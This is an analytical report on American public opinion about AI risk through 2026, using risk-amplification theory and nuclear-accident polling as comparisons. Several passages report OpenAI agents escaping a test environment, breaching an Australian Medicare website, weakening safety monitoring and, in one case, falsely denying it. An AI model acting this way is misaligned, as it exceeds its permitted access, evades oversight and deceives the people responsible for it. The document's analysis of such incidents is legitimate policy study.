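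By contrast, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature, lost a primary election in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis of campaign finance records by The Intercept. The two largest AI political networks, the industry-backed Leading the Future and its rival Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. His defeat may have shown other politicians that writing AI laws attracts well-funded opposition, although Bores thinks the money also made AI a more prominent political issue.

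By the autumn the super PACs were more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes them changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network. The super PACs may have feared that open support from the AI industry would hurt a candidate in a close race, or they may have preferred to build relationships with likely winners.

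### Whether the parties are dividing

Support could also fade sooner if Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about AI regulation, as they did about climate policy. The table shows the share of each party that supported regulation. The surveys asked different questions, so only rows from the same survey are comparable.

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials, 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 |
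| Local officials, 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Navigator, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The gap between Republican and Democratic local officials in support for regulation halved after ChatGPT appeared, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans moved more than Democrats by chance. The partisan gap barely changed between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys. Navigator found the lowest support among independents, at 56 per cent, which would be unexpected if opinion simply followed party lines.

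Republicans support some AI rules more than Democrats do, reversing the usual pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI software and hardware, the widest party gap in the survey. The parties were only two to six points apart on the poll's main safety proposals.

Politicians have divided over AI regulation more than voters have. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to block states from regulating AI. President Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Blocking state regulation is unpopular even within the party. Only 20 per cent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported it, compared with 16 per cent of all voters.

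Hatz and colleagues point out that voters often adopt their party leaders' position once an issue has become partisan. Republican voters have not had one clear position to follow, because The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that by May 2026 Trump was reportedly considering government oversight of new AI models. A fight between a Democratic Congress and a Republican president over a particular AI bill would give voters in both parties a much clearer position to follow, and it could widen the gap between them even if people's views of how dangerous AI is did not change.

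### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern in which public attention to a problem rises and falls even though nobody has solved the problem. The *issue-attention cycle* has five stages:

1. The problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
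3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, anxious or bored, and a different problem reaches its second stage.
5. The problem receives little attention apart from brief revivals, but the laws and agencies from the earlier stages often survive.

Orben's cycle of technology panics ends when people start worrying about a newer technology instead. In Downs's cycle, any new problem, such as a recession or a war, can draw attention away from the old one, so attention to AI could fade even if no newer technology replaces it as a source of worry.

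Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer much from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention. The first two conditions fit AI catastrophic risk well, because nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe and many people find AI useful. The third fits less well, because AI keeps producing events that resemble science fiction.

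One such event apparently made a difference in the Engagious focus groups. In July, warnings from AI company leaders left conservatives largely unmoved. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. Participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible after this change. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, so even a startling event may do little to raise public attention unless somebody tells people about it.

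The rise in public attention during 2026 looks like Downs's second stage. The third has hardly begun, because most voters have not yet had to give anything up for AI regulation. If the pattern holds, when a law passes matters more than how long public support lasts, because an agency that Congress sets up while people are paying attention can continue after they stop.

A fall in Navigator's priority figure in the first months after the election would not be enough to show that public attention to AI had begun to decline, because the end of campaign advertising could also explain it. Several falls in a row would be better evidence, especially if the share wanting more regulation stayed near two-thirds, since people would then still support regulation but have stopped thinking about it. A fall in the share wanting more regulation would be harder to interpret, because people satisfied with a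 strong new law would have no reason to ask for more. The clearest sign of decline would be no increase in the share calling AI a priority after another serious incident with as much news coverage as those of 2026.

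## How society magnifies or plays down AI risk

An AI incident can change public opinion only if people hear about it, and what they hear depends on who passes the news on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for studying this. They wanted to know why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and large economic losses, while some much deadlier ones attract little interest.

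*Risk amplification* is the process by which media, groups and institutions make public concern about a hazard grow beyond its direct effects. In *risk attenuation*, concern stays low or fades despite serious potential harm. The framework covers both, and follows a hazard through five steps:

1. Something happens, such as an accident, a leak or a scientific report of a new danger.
2. People receive information about it, called *signals*, from their own experience or from others.
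3. Scientists, journalists, agencies, campaigners and friends pass the signals on. Each leaves some out, stresses others and adds an interpretation.
4. The public responds. People decide what the event means, compare their views with those of their peers, and then tolerate the risk or act against it.
5. These responses have secondary effects, such as new laws, lawsuits, lost sales and lost trust. People notice those effects too, which can start another round.

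Secondary effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. Switzerland once recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 per cent for all producers. An AI company could likewise lose customers because of a competitor's accident.

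Kasperson and colleagues expected the third step to depend on how much information circulates, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it calls to mind. Repeated coverage can raise concern even when it is balanced. Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested this step by giving people balanced information about either a high-dread or a low-dread topic and having them pass messages from person to person along a chain. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, especially on the high-dread topic. Showing people the original information again did not correct the bias.

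### Accidents as signals

Slovic's main contribution to the framework is the idea that people judge an accident partly as a sign of future harm. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology. This is why unfamiliarity predicted so well which small accidents students would treat as warnings, even though it had predicted perceived risk poorly in the early surveys.

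Reacting this way can be reasonable. Suppose people see a 90 per cent chance that a new technology is well designed and a 10 per cent chance that it is badly designed. They expect a 5 per cent chance of an accident each year if it is well designed, and 50 per cent if it is not. They should then put the chance of an accident in the first year at 9.5 per cent. If one happens, the probability of bad design rises to about 53 per cent, and the chance of an accident the next year roughly triples to about 29 per cent, even if the first accident hurt few people. One more crash on an old railway changes such estimates very little, because people already know from its record how often trains crash.

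Events other than accidents can have the same effect. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that managers are concealing the risks. Reassurance can also backfire. If regulators say that a contaminant in drinking water is much less risky than other hazards, people may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people it will harm.

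### How hazards stay hidden

Kasperson and colleagues' examples of attenuation include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. People need some attenuation because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger they meet in a day, but it can also delay protection. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, describes a study of the American opioid crisis in which the public response stayed muted until 2011 while the warning signs increased. The study also found that economic incentives get too little attention in the framework, which is a serious gap for a subject like AI.

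The review also covers research on systemic risks, which spread through connected systems. People tend to underrate these risks because they seem distant and ambiguous, and because people distrust scientific assessments of them. Catastrophic risk from AI also seems distant and ambiguous to many people.

Information about a risk can be left out before it reaches journalists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from air. AI developers are often the first to know what their systems have done, so they have the first chance to leave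 something out.

### Warnings, incidents and laws from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No AI system had caused a catastrophe, but the statement still signalled danger to politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

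The table lists the main events since then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers and company leaders sign the extinction statement |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts an international AI Safety Summit |
| September 2025 | California enacts a law on large AI developers, in force from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts its RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government website |
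| July 2026 | Illinois enacts a law requiring audits; AI company employees publish an open letter |
| September 2026 | Company leaders call for a slowdown; Australia reveals the June breach |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents reach 19 |

Alarming incidents in 2026 did not produce the state laws. California and New York had already acted, and Illinois passed its law after the Australian breach but about two months before the public learned of it. The 2023 warnings came early enough to have influenced all three laws, but only evidence from the legislators could show whether they did.

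According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California and New York both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reporting directly counters attenuation at the source because it gives companies less power to decide what outsiders hear.

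On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The employees had made a similar request first, but this does not show that they persuaded their employers. Both groups may have been reacting to what they saw inside the companies.

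By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the autumn disclosures did not show that agents were misbehaving more in the autumn, though newspaper readers could easily have got that impression. Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied it.

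### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is the clearest example of amplification, because the known damage was small. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got past the access controls on a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

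Much of the anger was about the delay. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach. After a break-in that suggested OpenAI did not fully control its agents, the delay suggested that it could not be relied on to admit this. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) cites research showing that misconduct by organisations usually amplifies a risk more than anything else does, which fits the Australian reaction. But OpenAI may not have been the only reason the public heard so late. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

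News outlets in several countries covered the story within a day, many with "hack" or "breach" in the headline. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, also reported that three other government systems may have been compromised. A headline saying that an AI agent had opened unpublished statistics would have described the known damage just as well, but omitted the more important fact that the agent had bypassed a barrier meant to stop it.

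There is good evidence that the breach caused the secondary effects, because Albanese publicly linked them. He raised the breach with Altman and described it in a speech at the United Nations. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the government also ordered a forensic investigation. By November, Information Age was reporting plans for an Australian "crackdown" on AI. Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", which is close to Slovic's distinction between the harm an accident does and the harm it foreshadows.

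California's 15-day reporting rule was in force when the breach happened, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The rule requires companies to tell California's authorities, not foreign governments, and it covers only incidents the law counts as critical. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify, even if it is the kind of small accident that signals a larger risk.

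### What keeps concern about AI low

Everyday products are probably the most widespread influence making AI seem less risky. Kasperson and colleagues observed that direct experience of a hazard can be alarming, as with floods, or reassuring, as with driving. For most people, using AI is more like driving. In a British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, even three short tasks with ChatGPT made AI seem less threatening.

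Investors, AI companies and the businesses that rely on their products all lose money if rules slow development, and the industry's election spending in 2026 showed that some of them would pay to prevent that. They can also draw attention to AI's benefits. Kasperson and colleagues point out in their 2022 review that public debate can amplify a technology's benefits as well as its risks, though researchers have rarely studied this. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (2026), an experiment on health advice from AI, describes coverage of generative AI as moving between celebration and caution, so the same newspaper may amplify the risk one day and play it down the next.

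Other critics dismiss extinction as a fantasy. A few weeks after the 2023 statement, an editorial in the journal *Nature* called stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and urged people to discuss present harms instead. The *Washington Post* then described the danger as "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie put forward a version of the distraction hypothesis in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Google employs both Agüera y Arcas, a vice president and prominent critic of extinction warnings, and Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory and signed the extinction warning.

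Comparisons with science fiction can raise or lower public concern about AI. Films about killer robots make an AI catastrophe easy to imagine, which should increase dread, but they also make it easy to laugh at.

### How likely a catastrophe must be to deserve attention

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks dismissals of AI risk ignore this basic safety rule. Emergency doctors follow it when they examine many healthy patients to avoid missing one heart attack. The rule puts a heavier burden of proof on those who want to set a catastrophic risk aside than on those who want to investigate it.

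A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill 800,000. Anyone who wants to ignore the first danger therefore needs strong evidence that its probability is far below one in 10,000, not just doubt that it will happen. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from AI.

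One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 5 per cent, or 500,000 times the aviation figure. The comparison is loose, because the researchers were guessing about the whole future of a technology, while the aviation figure is a measured rate per flight. But even if their estimate was a thousand times too high, it would still be 500 times Price's limit.

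This is a good argument for studying the risk and against ridiculing people who raise it, but a weaker one for any particular rule. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, safety research will have done little harm, whereas a long ban could have done a great deal. People who expect AI to prevent a deadly pandemic could also use Price's principle to oppose a ban, since they see a small chance of avoiding an enormous loss. To choose between rules, a government would need a way to compare the risks on both sides, which Price's principle does not provide.

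### When developers issue the warnings

In most disputes about technology, companies reassure the public and outsiders raise the alarm. Kasperson and colleagues assumed this pattern when they wrote that a press release from the nuclear industry would be less credible than a message from an independent scientist. In Price's main historical example, which is similar, engineers at the company that supplied the Space Shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets warned in 1986 that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. At the AI companies, by contrast, the chief executives have signed warnings and kept releasing new systems.

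Developers may be candid when they warn about their own systems. They know those systems better than anyone else, and a company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers. Continuing to build the product is not necessarily hypocritical, because each company may believe that stopping alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. The letter is harder to explain as marketing, since it came from employees who asked for government involvement in pacing their own work.

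Others attribute the warnings to self-interest, but they disagree about how the companies benefit. The *Nature* editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2026. In November Amodei proposed federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they have not worked well, because three states have passed laws and Amodei is asking for a federal one.

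The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible, but New York's law does not fit its simplest form. The law exempts developers with lower revenues, so its costs fall on the largest companies rather than their small rivals. A large company might still support mild rules in the hope of avoiding strict ones. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that delay would leave Anthropic's business intact.

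The companies' warnings could be self-interested and still be true. Price advises ignoring attacks on a messenger's motives unless those motives affect the credibility of the message. Here they do to some extent, because outsiders can't check much of what the companies know. The best response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the companies, such as independent audits and incidents that other people can investigate.

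The public seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders. In the Engagious focus groups, the account of an escaped model seemed to move conservatives more than those leaders' warnings had.

### Can the framework be wrong?

Critics complain that the framework can explain any outcome after the fact, because any rise in concern counts as amplification and any fall as attenuation. This objection applies to the events of 2023 to 2026, which could illustrate either. A minor breach led to a speech at the United Nations, which could be read as amplification. But the public heard nothing about the breach for three months, and Congress still had no comprehensive AI law three years after the extinction statement, which could be read as attenuation.

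In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues accept that the framework does not predict social outcomes, but defend it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses to test. Evidence supports some of those hypotheses. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* examined 128 hazard events and found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks, so it is not just a label applied after the fact. Jagiello and Hills's experiment could also have contradicted the framework, if messages about the dreaded topic had stayed balanced.

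A deeper objection is that "amplification" implies exaggeration, as if experts knew the true risk and everyone else distorted it. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip made versions of this criticism in 1988. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to prevent it by writing that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. But the same article contrasts public reactions with experts' assessments and describes mental shortcuts that cause "distortions and errors", so the critics' reading was reasonable. The problem is worse for AI because experts disagree too widely to provide a baseline.

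Busby and Onggo suggest treating risk amplification as an accusation that one group makes against another. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 73 participants, including farmers, officials, virologists and mothers of young children, about diseases that spread from animals to people. Participants kept their own views and found reasons why others were exaggerating or underplaying the risk. The researchers had expected laypeople to correct their first impressions using expert advice, but found no evidence that they did. In a computer simulation built on these findings, mutual suspicion pushed the groups' views much further apart and left some anxiety in place indefinitely after an outbreak.

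The argument over AI looks similar. People who fear extinction often attribute their opponents' calm to money, and their opponents attribute the fear to hype or science fiction. Each explanation gives people a reason not to learn from the other side. Comparing public concern with an event's direct effects, instead of with its "true" risk, avoids taking sides. The reaction to the Medicare breach was far larger than the known damage, whether it was excessive or far too weak.

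A fair test on AI would require a prediction made in advance. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of two news reports about the same breach, which differ only in whether the company disclosed it after two days or three months. The framework implies that the late disclosure should increase demand for oversight more, even though the agent did the same thing in both versions.

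## Nuclear power and AI compared

Nuclear power has had three accidents large enough to show how the public reacts to one, while AI has not yet had any. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan melted down after a tsunami in March 2011. Polls from before and after these accidents show roughly how much an accident changes opinion about a dreaded technology, and for how long.

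### Three Mile Island

In 1994, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls on nuclear power. Rosa later summarised the pattern in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. A large majority of Americans supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public became ambivalent after it, and a large majority opposed building more plants after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60 per cent were still opposed and 26 per cent were in favour.

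Early support for nuclear power may have been weaker than that suggests. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll in which 48 per cent favoured more nuclear plants and 31 per cent opposed them.

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* draws on more than forty polls from the nine months after the accident. The polling firm Harris repeatedly asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. The table shows supporters' lead over opponents.

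| Date | Supporters' lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support had largely recovered by August, then fell again around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident. The inquiry may have revived the public's doubts without any new accident. By January, supporters' lead over opponents was 14 points smaller than before the accident, although opposition had risen only 7 points, because each person who changes sides narrows the lead by two.

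People's views of nuclear safety hardly changed after the Three Mile Island accident. The share who called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe was 64 per cent in October 1978 and 67 per cent the week after the accident. Support for new plants fell anyway, and distrust is one possible reason, since majorities consistently accused the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger.

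Opposition to living near a nuclear plant had grown before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, Harris found that 56 per cent opposed a plant in their community and 35 per cent accepted one, a sharp reversal of earlier results. The accident barely changed those figures. Gallup links the rise in local opposition between 1976 and 1986 to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the Harris figures suggest that much of it came before either accident.

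Question wording affected answers more than the accident did. Opposition to building plants varied by 40 percentage points across twelve questions, depending on how much assurance of safety each one included. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were answered, yet only 21 to 26 per cent disapproved of licensing more plants under better safety standards. Americans give similarly conditional answers about pausing AI.

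### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The effect of an accident on public attitudes can weaken and then grow again. The Dutch study *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) surveyed people two months before Chernobyl and three times afterwards. Attitudes to nuclear energy worsened after a month and had partly recovered after six, but by the end of 1987 they were more negative than in any earlier survey. People's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic accident also kept rising. However, *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* concludes that experience of a major accident can make a technology seem less threatening.

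*Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzes a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries, not including Japan, conducted in the weeks after the accident. Support for nuclear energy was 46.5 per cent, down from the 51 per cent who recalled supporting it before the accident. The survey had no earlier wave to check those memories against, and respondents had just answered questions about the disaster, which probably made them exaggerate the change. The Dutch study also suggests caution, because people's own accounts of how their attitudes had changed matched the observed changes only weakly.

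Panel studies avoid this problem. In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in the autumn before the Fukushima accident, immediately after it and half a year later. Average acceptance fell moderately, but people who had been relatively favourable before the accident mostly stayed so. Prior attitudes strongly influenced how people interpreted the accident.

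Countries differed much more than the average suggests. Support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, where it had been above 80 per cent, but by one point in Colombia and not at all in Spain. Latré and colleagues found larger falls in countries closer to Japan, but this pattern disappeared when they left out Japan's neighbours. Whether a country had nuclear plants or a free press made no clear difference. Bauer (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, argues that a country's memory of earlier nuclear incidents explains its response better than such objective facts.

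*Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) compared Japan with Britain. The share of Japanese people who thought the rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2011. In Britain, the share who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17 per cent in 2010 to 23 per cent in 2011. The British surveys switched from face-to-face to online interviews, so the rise may not be real, but support clearly did not collapse. Britons may have thought that a tsunami could not cause an accident like Fukushima at home.

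### How long the effects lasted

American support for nuclear power has since recovered, with interruptions. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, 57 per cent favoured using nuclear energy in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. People can accept existing plants and still oppose new ones, which may explain why this figure seems to contradict Rosa's. Support reached 62 per cent in 2010 and stayed ahead of opposition for several years after Fukushima. The only majority against nuclear energy in the series came in 2016, and by 2025 support was back at 61 per cent.

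Support for new plants has also grown. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports a rise from 43 to 59 per cent in five years. Even among Russians, who had lived through Chernobyl as Soviet citizens, support for developing nuclear energy rose from 14 per cent in 1990 to 58 per cent in 2016, according to Interfax's *Three-quarters of Russians believe modern NPPs safe* (2016).

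Opposition to nearby plants has lasted longer. Gallup (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans opposed a plant in their area in 2001 and 53 per cent did in March 2026. By then, a record 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Similarly, *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* found that three years after the Fukushima accident, perceived risk had largely returned to its earlier level, but people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than they had been before it.

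Years without a major accident in their own country do not always reassure people. *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* cites research finding that Japanese perceptions of nuclear risk stayed steady from 1983 to 2007, although Japan ran many reactors throughout.

### How much dread mattered

Nuclear power scored very high on both dread and unfamiliarity in Slovic's surveys, and fear of accidents is still the main reason people give for opposing it. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 44 per cent of those against more plants cited safety and 14 per cent cited toxic waste. In the Dutch study, attitudes to nuclear energy became more closely related over time to the perceived chance of a catastrophe.

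Dread does not explain changes in support for nuclear power very well. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded hazard in Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, yet in those years more Americans favoured than opposed its use. Changes in perceived benefit may explain more, since people can dread a technology and still decide that they need it. Gallup notes that support reached its 2016 low when petrol was cheap, and that high inflation may have helped it recover after 2021.

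Nuclear power's connection with weapons probably made the dread worse. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes how early opponents worried about reactors heating rivers, and how radiation from weapons tests later led people to ask about reactor waste. Canadians also associated nuclear power with war, although Canada had no nuclear weapons programme like the American one.

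Rosa attributes distrust of the nuclear industry to past accidents and to the industry's promises of safe operation, cheap electricity and easily managed waste. Someone who had believed those promises could lose confidence in the industry without dreading radiation.

### From public concern to rules and closures

The United States already had a dedicated nuclear regulator before the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over in 1975 from an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the accident, the commission delayed new operating licences, demanded changes to equipment and training, and required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. The evacuation requirement let local officials obstruct plants they did not want. On Long Island, officials refused to take part in evacuation planning for the newly built Shoreham plant, which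 closed without operating commercially.

Public distrust could also protect existing rules. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of American attitudes after the accident, describes record-low trust in the nuclear industry as offsetting the industry's pressure for looser regulation.

The Three Mile Island accident did not start the decline in orders for new nuclear plants. Rosa dates the last order to 1978, the year before the accident. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly than utilities expected, and building costs had been rising. Cohen and Lichter wrote in *Nuclear Power* (1983) that there had been no new orders and many cancellations since the accident. Many plants already under construction still opened, and 44 of the 94 reactors operating in 2025 started up in the 1980s. Cost and public concern are hard to separate, because stricter rules and local disputes also made plants slower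 and more expensive to build.

Chernobyl led to calls for stronger international oversight. According to Resources' *Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended a large expansion of its safety work, including guidelines for preventing severe accidents.

Governments reacted differently to Fukushima. Germany reversed a recent decision to keep its reactors running and set a 2022 deadline for closing them. Japan temporarily shut down all its reactors in 2012. The Polish magazine Academia (2011) reported that more than 94 per cent of votes in an Italian referendum went against new plants. Britain kept its plans to expand nuclear power. Public opinion was only one influence on these decisions, as Poortinga and Aoyagi point out about Japan.

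### Was the response excessive?

People who think the public overreacted to nuclear power can point out that Three Mile Island did no apparent damage to anyone's health. Cohen and Lichter argued that activists and the media had taken decisions away from experts, most of whom still strongly supported nuclear power. Closing plants also does harm, which people notice less than an accident. Japan burned more oil and gas after its shutdowns, and one estimate put the rise in carbon dioxide emissions at 60 to 250 million tonnes if fossil fuels replaced nuclear power in the longer term. The evacuation around Fukushima killed some elderly patients.

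The best argument for the public's view of nuclear power is that people were often right to distrust those in charge. Two independent inquiries found that the Fukushima accident was preventable, and the one ordered by Japan's parliament found that the operator, the government and regulators had neglected basic safety requirements. Strict rules may also have helped keep nuclear power's death toll low, so the low toll does not prove that they were unnecessary.

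Japan's inquiries into the Fukushima accident make a strong case for a more independent regulator and better emergency planning. They make a weaker case for closing well-run reactors in places without tsunamis, especially if coal or gas replaces them. Similarly, an AI accident that exposed careless testing would justify stricter testing, but a permanent ban would need a further argument that no amount of testing could make such systems safe.

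### Where AI resembles nuclear power and where it differs

Public concern about AI has come before any disaster. Most Americans likewise opposed a nuclear plant in their own community before the Three Mile Island accident. But nuclear power as a whole had more public goodwill then than AI has now. In October 1978, its supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one. In the summer of 2026, 39 per cent of Americans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative and only 18 per cent expected it to be positive, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

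The public has also distrusted the developers of both technologies. Most Americans have little or no trust in AI company leaders, and the Australian government's anger at OpenAI's late disclosure of the Medicare breach resembles the public's anger at Metropolitan Edison.

AI has had no accident as visible as Three Mile Island, which almost every American had heard of within weeks. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the escaped OpenAI model. AI incidents involve many companies and products, and people can dismiss each one as a fault in a particular system. A reactor accident was harder to dismiss that way. In three early polls after Three Mile Island, 50 to 75 per cent of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence.

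People also notice the benefits of AI more directly than those of nuclear power. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, so a household would notice a nuclear phase-out only through its bills or a shortage. But 59 per cent of Americans in the Annenberg survey had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and many of them would notice if a product disappeared. This should make people more reluctant to ban existing products than to stop more powerful ones.

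The United States has no federal AI regulator with powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company needs a licence from the commission to run a reactor, so the commission could respond to Three Mile Island by changing licence conditions. The new state AI laws require reports or audits but not licences, so agencies have no licence conditions to tighten. People alarmed about AI would first have to persuade legislators to create new powers.

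### Data centres

AI most closely resembles nuclear power in needing permission for its buildings. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent of respondents in March 2026 opposed a local AI data centre and 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant, in answer to questions with parallel wording. Opposition to data centres was also higher than the highest Gallup has recorded for nuclear plants, 63 per cent.

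Opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans against a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28 per cent in January to 50 per cent in October. The October figure is lower than Gallup's, probably because the questions differed, but the trend is consistent with the 12-point rise that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found between spring and summer.

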